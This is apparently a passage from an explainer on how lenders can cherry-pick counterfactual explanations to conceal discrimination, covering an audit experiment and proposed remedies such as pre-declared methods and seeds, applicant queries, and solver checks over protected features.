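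The weak point is that outsiders see only the specification the lender states. Suppose a woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan. One counterfactual changes her gender and adds €3,000 to her income. Another adds €1,000, makes her job permanent and makes her a year older. The first changes fewer features, but the second is closer by straight-line distance on rescaled features, at 1.025 against 1.044. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at both and then announce that it ranks by distance.

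Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a lender that hid every counterfactual involving sex, marital status or relationship. They used DiCE to explain a random forest trained on census data.

| What the auditor knows | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything stated, with ranking by distance | Rerunning the code exposed the cherry-picking |
| Everything stated, with ranking by number of changes | No discrepancy in the first 10 cases, but 8 in the first 100 |
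| The code, but not the random seeds | Different seeds often changed the quality of explanations more than the cherry-picking did |
| Only the explanations | Almost never possible to rule out cherry-picking |

Without the seeds, an auditor can't assume that cherry-picked explanations will be worse. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the explanations that avoided the three features changed fewer features on average. An auditor can sometimes tell from the explanations alone that a lender has misdescribed its model. For example, a lender can't be using a linear model if its counterfactuals show a higher income helping women and hurting men.

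### Fixing the method or opening the model

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal duties in adversarial settings. A complex model has no single true explanation to compare with the lender's, so the lender can choose one that serves its own interests without anyone noticing. They add that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation would usually do better to test the decisions directly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also states that post hoc methods cannot certify fairness.

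Hinns and colleagues propose limiting the lender's choices in advance. Each industry would agree on the explanation method, the ranking rule and the reporting format, and lenders would have to declare their random seeds beforehand. This would stop a lender from choosing a ranking after seeing the results, but it would not ensure that the applicant gets the explanation they need. If the agreed rule is to report the nearest counterfactual, a rejected job applicant could learn that another year of experience would have changed the decision, but not that a different race would also have changed it.

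Huang and Grote would instead let applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this kind of access, which answers much of Bordt and colleagues' objection because applicants test the decisions directly and the lender no longer selects what to reveal. The questions are limited because answers can leak private data or let someone copy the model. Applicants also have to trust that the answers come from the model that made the decision, since only someone with access to the lender's systems can check this.

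A limit on questions makes some discrimination hard to find. Huang and Grote note that a model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of their own race. With ten yes-or-no protected features, there are 1,023 combinations to test. If a solver can handle the model, it could cover them all in a single check of whether changing only protected features can reverse the decision. If it can, those features form a weak contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the lender has no such explanation to select from among them. A regulator or court could run the check without showing the model to the applicant, much as the EU court's ruling on trade secrets lets them examine information that the applicant may not see. The check would still miss a model that discriminates through a stand-in such as a postcode, unless the regulator added the postcode to the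 list of protected features.
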